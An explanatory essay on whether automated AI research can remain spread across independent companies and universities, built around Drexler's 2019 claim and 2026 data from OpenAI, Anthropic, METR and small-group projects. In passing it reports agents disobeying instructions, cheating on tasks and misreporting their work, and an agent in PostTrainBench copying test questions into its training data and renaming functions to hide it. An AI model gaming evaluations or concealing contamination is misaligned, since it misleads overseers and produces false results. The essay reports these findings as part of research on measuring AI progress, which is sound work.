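# Whether automated AI research can stay spread across independent companies and universities

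## The claim and how far automation has gone

Automation of AI research is the use of AI systems for tasks that people used to do in developing new AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. By 2017 it existed in modest forms, such as programs that searched for better neural-network designs. It grew quickly from 2025, as AI models began to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use tools such as code editors and computing clusters. By 2026 agents wrote most of the code at several frontier companies (those that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google).

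Companies, university departments and independent institutes all do AI research. They choose their own problems, decide whether to publish their results, and compete for staff and for compute, the computing power used to train models and run experiments and agents. Development is decentralised when many groups do AI research and make decisions independently, and none holds most of the capability. Concentration means that research capability gathers in one or a few organisations, or that control within an organisation passes to fewer people. As AI systems take over more of the work, research could stay decentralised or become concentrated. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, discussed this question briefly in 2019 in terms that are still used.

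### Drexler's claim

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would improve through ordinary research and development, as specialised AI systems took over one research task after another. He was disputing the idea of a single machine that repeatedly rewrites itself to become more intelligent. He reasoned that advances in AI allow the automation of human tasks in general, and that these include the parts of AI research that people still do. Improvement then feeds on itself, but the process involves a whole technology and the people who develop it.

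Such a loop could run in one organisation or across hundreds, and Section 34 of the report discusses this. It observes that when Drexler wrote it, between 2016 and 2018, independent groups, mostly in companies and universities, were doing the most advanced AI research. He expects further automation to increase the advantages that some of these groups get from proprietary tool sets (software that outsiders cannot use), integrated systems and large-scale corporate resources. He still holds that strong automation is compatible with continued decentralisation.

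Drexler regards the automation of AI research as the most direct path to steeply accelerating progress. If private and fast-improving tools drive the acceleration, wide gaps could open between competing groups, and the leader would in effect be the only one with strong capabilities. This could happen without any company buying or closing another, since the trailing groups can carry on as before and still cease to matter. However, *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to speed up or to level off.

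Drexler thinks decentralisation is possible because he sees who owns the research, how tightly the tools fit together and how the work breaks down into tasks as "only loosely coupled". Researchers could do the same tasks whether they worked in one organisation or many.

When Drexler writes in section 33 that he expects AI research capacity to spread widely, beyond any "box", he is referring to AI systems rather than organisations. He denies that one system will ever hold more capability than the rest of the world's systems combined, and a single company running ten thousand different systems would be consistent with this. In the same paragraph he describes access to large-scale machine resources as critical to competitive performance, which does not favour small groups.

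### What "compatible" commits Drexler to

The word "compatible" can mean three things. It can mean that decentralised development is possible, because nothing about the technology of automated research prevents it. It can mean that research will probably stay decentralised. Or it can mean that once research was evenly spread, competition between the groups, left to itself, would not undo that spread.

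The claims that decentralised research is possible, likely and stable need very different support. The claim that it is possible can be defeated only by an argument that automation forces concentration. For instance, if automated research worked only as one indivisible system that used half the world's chips, there could be at most two such systems, and decentralisation would be impossible. Judging whether it is likely requires estimates of how strong the various pressures are. Judging whether it is stable requires an account of how the groups respond to one another. If a group slightly ahead can use its better models to pull further ahead, and the others cannot copy those models in time, an even field is possible but will not last.

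Whether dispersion is likely is also a separate question from whether it is stable. Governments might pay for a dozen independent research centres, making dispersion likely even where competition alone would erode it. Conversely, a dozen equal competitors might keep one another in balance indefinitely, but never come to exist because one company had no rivals from the start.

Drexler claims only that automated AI research could stay dispersed. He gives no probability that it will and no model of how rivals behave. In his section title he calls automation compatible with "both strong and weak centralization", which doesn't predict either outcome. In the passage on decentralised development, he uses "likely" only once, for the growing advantages of private tools, integration and corporate resources, and he writes that wide gaps between groups "could" follow. In the closing lines he treats the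 distribution of capability as partly open to choice. Policy might favour concentrating capabilities to allow central control, or dividing complementary capabilities among institutions to allow transparency between them.

Drexler does not predict in section 34 that universities and smaller companies will keep up, and his actual forecasts lean the other way. A widening gap between companies in 2026 would therefore not refute him. It would be evidence about how likely research is to stay spread out and how stable that arrangement would be. Drexler named the pressures that affect both but left others to measure their size.

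### Between groups and inside a group

Concentration can happen between groups, when research capability gathers in one or a few organisations, or inside a group, when fewer people control what an organisation does. Drexler's section deals with the first kind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) discuss the second in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They point out that automation reduces the need for human researchers, and argue that if a company comes to need radically fewer of them, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks from colleagues or from outside.

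Research capability can stay spread across companies while control over it passes to a few people, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose ten equally capable companies each employ 1,000 researchers, and all ten automate, each keeping five people to direct its agents. There are still ten equal companies, but the number of people involved in the research has dropped from 10,000 to 50. If instead nine of the companies fail and the survivor hires everyone, keeps its teams autonomous and lets staff committees veto large projects, capability is concentrated in one organisation but control within it remains widely shared.

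The number of groups is also a poor measure of how evenly capability is spread among them. In a world with a hundred groups, one might run 90.1 per cent of all AI experiments and the other ninety-nine 0.1 per cent each. In a world with only five groups, each might run a fifth. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard economic measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the shares. It comes to about 0.81 for the hundred groups and 0.20 for the five. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal-sized groups that would produce the same figure, which is roughly 1.2 in the first world and 5 in the second. The first world does not meet the definition of decentralised development used here, because one group holds most of the capability.

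### How an AI model comes about

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets those values. In the long first phase a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Later phases often use reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more common. Running the finished model is inference. The largest training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

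A run of that size costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers first test ideas on small models and use the results to predict what will work on large ones. The paper on measurement by Chan and colleagues divides this work into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. Someone then has to write the code that reorders the data, train two small models that differ only in the ordering, watch both runs for faults, compare the scores, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes. If the gain survives, the team may build the change into the next big training run, though most ideas do not get that far.

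Agents now do much of the middle of this process. In one internal Anthropic test, a model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the average speed-up achieved by the company's best model rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about fifty-two-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and does not carry over to real training runs. Agents also help maintain computing infrastructure. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the cluster and little else. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours,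 work that would normally have taken two or three days.

Some agents have gone through all four stages. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

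Choosing what to do is still the models' main weakness, though they have improved. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off on an unproductive course, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the models because the researchers had all made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues, writing on the prospect of an intelligence explosion, also report that some agents disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their own work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6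 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers at the company can solve in hours or days.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research problems chosen by people. It can handle some problems that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher, still under human supervision, is March 2028.

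By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. That is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, so the average researcher had roughly one agent running around the clock on each working day. Use varied widely. The median researcher's agents used over $600 of inference a day at list prices, while the heaviest tenth of users spent more than $7,000.

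An agent-workday measures time, which is only a loose guide to work done. An agent may accomplish in an hour what takes a person a week, or may spend the hour on a dead end. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its records of agent use are incomplete. Taken at face value, the ratio means that agents supplied about three quarters of the hours worked, but they may not have made three quarters of the decisions.

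OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition of the intern, and an AI classifier judged whether they succeeded.

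The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to the use of agents but adds that its compute supply also grew greatly over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. The count is conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

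The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

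Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents speed up 80 per cent of a project tenfold, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 per cent took no time at all, the project would go only five times faster. Anthropic has seen this effect in practice. Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

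In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed broader measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide up their compute. To measure the share of research, Anthropic adopted a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works entirely alone). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method in some detail. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents and grouped them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

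On this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, but none of it reached AL5. The 26 per cent is therefore not fully "autonomous", because a person still set the task and supervised the work. The ratings also depend on the judgment of an Anthropic model, which was grading the company's own AI. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to verify such numbers.

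OpenAI's hours can't be compared with Anthropic's lines of code and task ratings to tell which company has automated more, but together these measures show that automation is well advanced at both. Google also told METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas. This gives some support to the possibility of decentralisation, though three very large corporations are a small sample of the companies and universities Drexler had in mind.

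### An outside assessment

METR also carried out the only detailed outside check on these claims. Its staff spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier.

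The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Code per engineer rose eightfold, staff believed that their output had risen fourfold, and the models improved about twice as fast. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be compared exactly, but the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to actual progress, much as Amdahl's law would suggest.

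In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot retrace most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the report discloses that the company cut most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company is therefore keeping private details of how its research has sped up that, in its own view, could help rivals catch up.

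## How automated research divides among separate groups

Others can still take part in research when a company withholds the details of its own, if the work can be divided into tasks that outsiders can do with the tools available to them. Drexler's case for continued decentralisation depends on this being possible. Small companies, universities and individuals have been testing it in practice since 2025.

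### The argument from separate tasks

In section 10 of his report, Drexler describes how developers build AI systems. They combine generic components and training methods with the products of earlier projects, train the result on data for a particular task, measure its performance and revise it. He thinks automation is unlikely to eliminate this structure, because all research and development links discovering general principles to building particular systems.

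Specialised AI tools can then take over the tasks one by one. One tool might propose network designs while another cleans training data and a third monitors for faults. People gradually move from technical work to describing what they want and judging whether they got it.

An AI system that builds other AI systems is itself a product of research, so better research produces better systems of this kind without any of them having to rewrite itself. Tools for designing networks and cleaning data may come from separate projects that share no code, and the next generation of systems still benefits from both.

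The argument also depends on a step from separate tasks to separate owners, which Drexler supports least. He observes that "loosely coupled activities" were already enough to advance the whole field. In section 33 he adds that AI techniques and uses are growing more varied, and that any AI architecture is software that people can train and run as often as they like for different purposes.

These are good reasons to expect many systems. For those systems to have many independent owners, each group must also be able to get the tools for its part of the work, and groups must share their results in a form that others can use. Car making divides into separate tasks too, but a carmaker can leave brakes to another firm only because it can buy them.

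### How cleanly the tasks come apart

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the most detailed list of the tasks, expanding the six-part scheme OpenAI used for its agents' output into more than sixty entries. O\*NET is a US government database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks within them. O\*NET's entries are too broad to track the automation of AI research. A typical one is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's entries are narrower, such as watching a training run and catching faults as they arise. Its staff split a task in two whenever they thought AI might take over the parts at very different times.

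They compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, without observing researchers at work, and they ask readers to correct it. They also concede that future AI systems might make progress in ways unlike human research. For example, agents that share results directly may not need memos summarising them. Drexler's universal structure of research could then partly reflect human habits.

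Evidence from a working project supports the idea that automation arrives task by task. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a fully open model for mathematics and search, the model's core contributors rated how independently AI did each of eleven kinds of task. They rated running experiments and deployment engineering at level 4 on the team's scale, where AI works independently towards objectives people set. They rated designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures people have laid down. The other seven were at level 3. These ratings are the team's own impressions of one project, but they fit OpenAI's finding that agents did little high-level planning.

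Tasks can be hard to divide among different people even if AI learns them at different times. AI researchers whom Epoch interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* mentioned that a researcher may need to know in detail how an experiment was implemented. A surprising result might reflect a real effect or a bug, and whoever wrote the code is best placed to tell which. A group that chose experiments but left the coding to outsiders would therefore make worse choices.

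An overall figure for automation can also hide how the tasks connect. If AI leads a quarter of a company's work, that quarter might consist of scattered tasks with people in between, or it might include whole lines of research in which AI leads every task from idea to result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes that companies report the level of automation for each kind of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. The tasks in such a line still exist, but they leave few openings for an outside group to contribute.

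Drexler expected different tools for different tasks, which has come true only partly. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that uses several AI models. OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and critiques code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and two other OpenAI models read charts and review drafts. All four are general-purpose language models, and they come from only two companies. Small groups in 2026 seldom build a tool for one research task from scratch, because it is far cheaper to rent a general model and write software around it. As a result, a handful of companies supply the models for every task, whereas in Drexler's picture a specialist could have made a living by supplying one tool.

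### The six phases from the outside

Epoch AI rates tasks by how much of the work AI does. The ratings don't cover who is in a position to do the tasks, which differs between Epoch AI's six phases.

Deciding what to study takes little computing power. A group can have a rented model propose ideas, search the literature for earlier attempts and rank what is left. But the group may lack the information it needs to choose well. For example, Epoch regards the decision whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later phases of training as a matter of "taste". People who have watched earlier recipes succeed or fail on large models are better placed to make that decision, and they mostly work at companies that train large models. Other groups can learn little about the failures from the literature, because failed attempts are seldom published.

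Universities can design small-scale experiments as well as anyone. They have a harder time designing a series of runs that predicts how a very large model will behave, because someone eventually has to train the large model to check the prediction.

Outsiders come closest to matching frontier companies in engineering. Anyone with a credit card can buy access to coding agents, and the standard software for training models is free. Engineers at a frontier company may have better internal tools or earlier access to a new model, but a modest budget is enough for outsiders to start doing the same kind of work.

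The running phase is the hardest for outsiders to work on. Epoch divides it into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping a deployed model available to users. A group with a single rented GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) can have an agent monitor a training run and restart it after a fault. But it cannot practise the other two skills, because it doesn't have tens of thousands of chips to maintain or many users to serve.

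In the analysis phase, a group can examine its own experiments as closely as it likes. It can also query a commercial model and study the answers, but it needs the company's permission to inspect the model's parameters. Any group can communicate its results, and universities may do this better than companies because they have fewer secrets to protect.

Outside groups can take some part in every phase, but they do not know enough about what happens at large scale and do not have enough computing power to find out.

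### Experiments that fit on one chip

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed how much one person can automate. His system, autoresearch, gives a coding agent a single file of training code and judges its edits only by how well a small language model predicts unseen text. The agent edits the file and trains the model for up to five minutes. If the predictions improve, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else.

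Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to train it to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes saved 11 per cent of the training time on code that an expert had already tuned by hand.

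About 97 per cent of the attempts failed, which matters little when each takes five minutes. The method suits questions that can be answered with short runs. If each attempt took three months, as the largest training runs do, 700 attempts would occupy a single cluster for 175 years.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the first phase of training to make it follow instructions and solve problems. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), most of them from institutes in Tübingen, tested whether agents could do this work alone. They gave each agent a base model (one that has been through the first phase only), a target test, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The agent had to find its own data, write its own training code and submit a better model. The researchers used four base models with up to four billion parameters and seven tests,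 for a total of 28 combinations. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and the use of software tools.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained base models and 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' makers had post-trained. The gain over the base models is smaller than it looks, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. When the researchers put a few worked examples in front of each question, the same models scored 18.1 per cent without any training, about five points below the best agent.

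Agents did better than the professionals on narrow targets. One brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions correctly, against 67 per cent for Google's own post-trained version. But Google's team was making a general assistant, while the agent only had to pass one test. The result shows that an outside group can cheaply specialise an existing model, which is useful for research on a particular problem. It is much weaker evidence that such a group could produce a competitive general model.

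Running all 28 combinations cost $600 to $750 in fees for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to $840 for GPU time, which an ordinary university department could afford. But the agents needed supervision. An AI judge that audited the code flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminated data 12 times in 84 runs. In some cases the agent had copied test questions into its training data, and once it renamed the functions to disguise them. A small group that uses agents to run its experiments must be able to catch such contamination, or it will publish gains that do not exist.

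Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent, less than half the score of Opus 4.6 about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5 per cent on one of the four base models, whose official version scored 44.8. A score on one base model is not comparable with an average over four, but here the agent closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the official version.

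Better commercial models account for only some of the progress. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's work. DataMaster arranges different attempts at preparing data in a tree and records what the agent can reuse. AutoTrainess makes the agent follow explicit steps for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Groups can do this kind of work without owning a frontier model, and it fits quite well with Drexler's picture of separate contributions to a common technology.

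### From an idea to a paper

The AI Scientist covers more of the research process, from the first idea to the finished manuscript. Researchers at Sakana AI, a small company in Tokyo, and at universities in Oxford and British Columbia built the system. Given a broad theme, it proposes research ideas and discards any that resemble existing papers too closely. It then runs experiments as a branching search, writing code for several variants, dropping or repairing those that fail, and developing the most promising ones further. The search begins with a first working version, then proceeds to tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones mattered. Finally, the system writes the paper and reviews it.

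Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by their AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were written by AI, but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. According to Sakana AI, the paper scored higher than 55 per cent of the human-written papers.

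That workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. One acceptance out of three is therefore below the workshop's average, although chance could easily explain the difference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, without altering the text. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They said the system's common failings included underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and invented citations.

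The experiment is stronger as a demonstration of who can automate research. A small company and a few academics built a system that goes through nearly all of Epoch's phases for small computational experiments, using models that anyone could rent. They also found that an automated reviewer scored the papers higher when the underlying language model was newer. The AI Scientist therefore gets better whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model. As Drexler expected, improvement spreads across organisations here without any self-rewriting machine, but most of it passes from the model developers to the groups that use their models.

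### Rebuilding AlphaEvolve

Outsiders sometimes have to reproduce a tool that its owner does not share. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the high-scoring versions. Google has used it on open problems in mathematics and to make its own computing systems more efficient.

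Google's AlphaEvolve paper dates from June 2025, and before the end of that year anyone could download OpenEvolve, an open-source system that follows the same approach. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve keeps an archive of varied programs in several separate populations, which occasionally exchange members so that the search does not settle too early on one kind of solution. The references in *ArchAgent v2* (2026) date Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve to September 2025. It chooses more carefully which programs to build on, rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones, and switches between language models based on how well they perform.

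Outside researchers have since moved beyond these copies. *CVEvolve* (2026) presents an agent for processing scientific data. The agent can inspect the data and try several designs before it submits a candidate, whereas OpenEvolve follows a fixed sequence. On data that neither system had used in its search, CVEvolve's best program had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve's. CVEvolve's developers made this comparison, on a task they chose.

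A group that reads a good description can evidently rebuild a research tool in months. These comparisons do not show that the copies are as good as AlphaEvolve, because nobody ran AlphaEvolve itself. The copies also reproduce only the search procedure, so a group must still obtain the language model used inside it and the computers that test the candidates.

### Renting a researcher

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a problem that had been open for decades: how to find a minimum spanning tree without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2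 Astra, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

OpenAI had released that model the same month, so academics could use a commercial product to get a major result without joining a large company or running a computing cluster. The problem was unusually well suited to this because it belongs to the theory of algorithms, and a proof needs no training runs. A reader can check a proof in full, whereas testing a claim about how to train large models requires a large model.

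Whether such researchers are independent depends on what one counts. Academics with a rented model decide for themselves what to ask it and what to publish, but they keep the capability only while OpenAI sells it at a price they can afford. If a thousand laboratories each rented the same amount from each of three suppliers, the effective number of groups, calculated from the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, would be a thousand counting by laboratory and three counting by supplier.

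One can estimate how much a group depends on its supplier by asking what it would lose if the supplier cut it off. In the March results of Rank and colleagues, the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored 23.2, 21.6 and 21.4 per cent, differences about as large as those between repeated runs of the same model. A group that lost one supplier could therefore have moved to another with little loss in performance. Losing all three would have hurt more, since the best Chinese model, GLM-5, scored 13.9. The Chinese fallback had improved by November. In *TrainExplorer*'s figures for a single base model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 30.3 per cent, nearly level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 30.8 and about six points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If a fallback is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no supplier can later withdraw it.

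These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. They also assume that suppliers will not all impose the same restrictions at once, because switching suppliers would not help if they did.

The software around a model can also tie a group to its supplier. In Rank and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent in OpenAI's own agent software but 7.7 per cent, barely above an untrained base model, in the open-source alternative OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with OpenCode, so a good open alternative is possible. Some small companies specialise in such software. Poetiq, using only the interfaces available to ordinary customers, had AI build a set of programs to guide a model through coding problems. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on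 a test of competitive programming from 78.6 to 90.9 per cent. With the same software, unchanged, GPT-5.5 scored 93.9 per cent, so a group with software like this can change suppliers and keep what it has built.

Other startups want to supply the automated researcher themselves. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to found Mirendil, which has raised $200 million. Neyshabur wants "every scientist in the world" to have the power of a frontier AI laboratory (Lichtenberg, 2026, *An ex–Anthropic researcher wants to democratize recursive self-improvement to help advance science*). He worries that one or two laboratories could move much faster than everyone else.

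Mirendil trained its first model from scratch, which the company says took three and a half months and less than $10 million of computing. One researcher directed agents that wrote over 99 per cent of the code, and Neyshabur said this researcher did work that usually takes a team of hundreds. If the same approach works for better models, a shortage of skilled staff will keep out fewer newcomers. But most university departments cannot afford $10 million, and the low cost does not show how close the model comes to the best ones.

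Neyshabur does not think AI can replace scientists yet. He said that models can now pick the most promising of five research directions, but that people must still set priorities. This division of work suits the customers he has in mind, such as a company working on Alzheimer's disease, which knows its own problem better than any AI developer.

The company Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to automate AI research before it had published any technical results. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company has since reported early work on model training and on low-level code for GPUs. GV, the venture-capital arm of Google's parent company, led the funding round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. New suppliers of automated research would make the market less concentrated, but some of them will have started with money from companies that already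 dominate it.

### From small models to large ones

Small groups have achieved most of their results on small models. Karpathy's 20 changes kept their value on a model with twice as many layers, which is encouraging, but that model was also small. The agents in PostTrainBench never trained a model with more than four billion parameters. Anthropic's agents developed a method for supervising a stronger model, but the company could not cleanly transfer it to models of the size it sells, even though it had large models to test it on.

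Automated search can produce false discoveries. If one useless change in a hundred looks good by luck, 700 attempts will produce about seven of them. Longer searches can also exploit flaws in the test. *The Little Scientist* (2026) ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third open system on the same task, using a stand-in score to guide the search. Programs from the middle of the runs did well on real data, with results of around 0.85 to 0.88, but those from the end, which had nearly perfect stand-in scores, fell to about 0.6 or found nothing. Groups that can afford to test their discoveries at full scale will notice such failures, but others may go on building on them.

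The opposite mistake, rejecting a useful method, is harder to detect. Some methods may bring no benefit until a model is large, and a group that trains only small models would discard them. Cheap agents don't solve this problem, because they let the group test many more ideas but only on small models.

The problem is less serious for work that does not depend on the size of a model, and small groups can contribute most reliably there. A proof about spanning trees, for example, is valid whoever finds it. Software that connects models to their tools can also carry over between models of different sizes, because many of an agent's failures come from malformed commands or outdated assumptions about a program, which affect large and small models alike. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that improvements made to one such system, LIFE-HARNESS, using a model of four billion parameters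 extended to seventeen other models without retraining.

Groups outside the frontier companies are least able to improve the training of the largest models, where a lead would matter most. A university that finds a faster training method on small models can publish it, and a frontier company can try it in its next large run without telling the university whether it worked.

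## Tools and models that companies keep for themselves

Universities can use a company's tools only if the company sells them or gives them away. Drexler expected proprietary tool sets to increase some groups' advantages over others. By 2026 the most useful tool in AI research was a general-purpose model, which a company can use in its own research and sell to competitors.

### How a private model becomes an advantage

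When a frontier company trains a better model, its own staff normally use it first. During this period of internal deployment, the company's agents run on a model that nobody else can rent. They write code, monitor training runs and analyse experiments, and this work goes into the next model, which staff again use first. The company may later sell access to the earlier model, perhaps in a weaker form, or it may never sell it.

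Staff can start using a model before it is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that its staff widely used a model called Mythos during the later stages of the model's development. OpenAI's researchers likewise used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

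Suppose a company's private model makes research *s* times as fast as the best model that others can rent, and the company keeps it to itself for *d* weeks. The company does *s* × *d* weeks of work in the time an outside group does *d*, so it gains (*s* − 1) × *d* weeks. With a speed-up of 25 per cent, it gains three weeks from a twelve-week delay and nothing if it releases the model immediately.

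This calculation applies only to groups that have to rent their models. A rival company with an equally good unreleased model loses no time to the delay, while a university department loses the full three weeks and may lose as much again with the next model. Delayed release may therefore widen the gap between the frontier companies and everyone else more than it widens the gaps among the frontier companies.

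Nobody outside the companies knows the value of *s*. Anthropic's staff estimated how much more they produce with Claude than with no AI model, but the advantage of a private model depends on how much better it is than the best model on sale. There is some evidence that private tools did not cause the largest jump in capability of early 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos that outsiders could use, the model improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would suggest. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research, although it was less confident in its overall assessment of automated research than for any earlier model.

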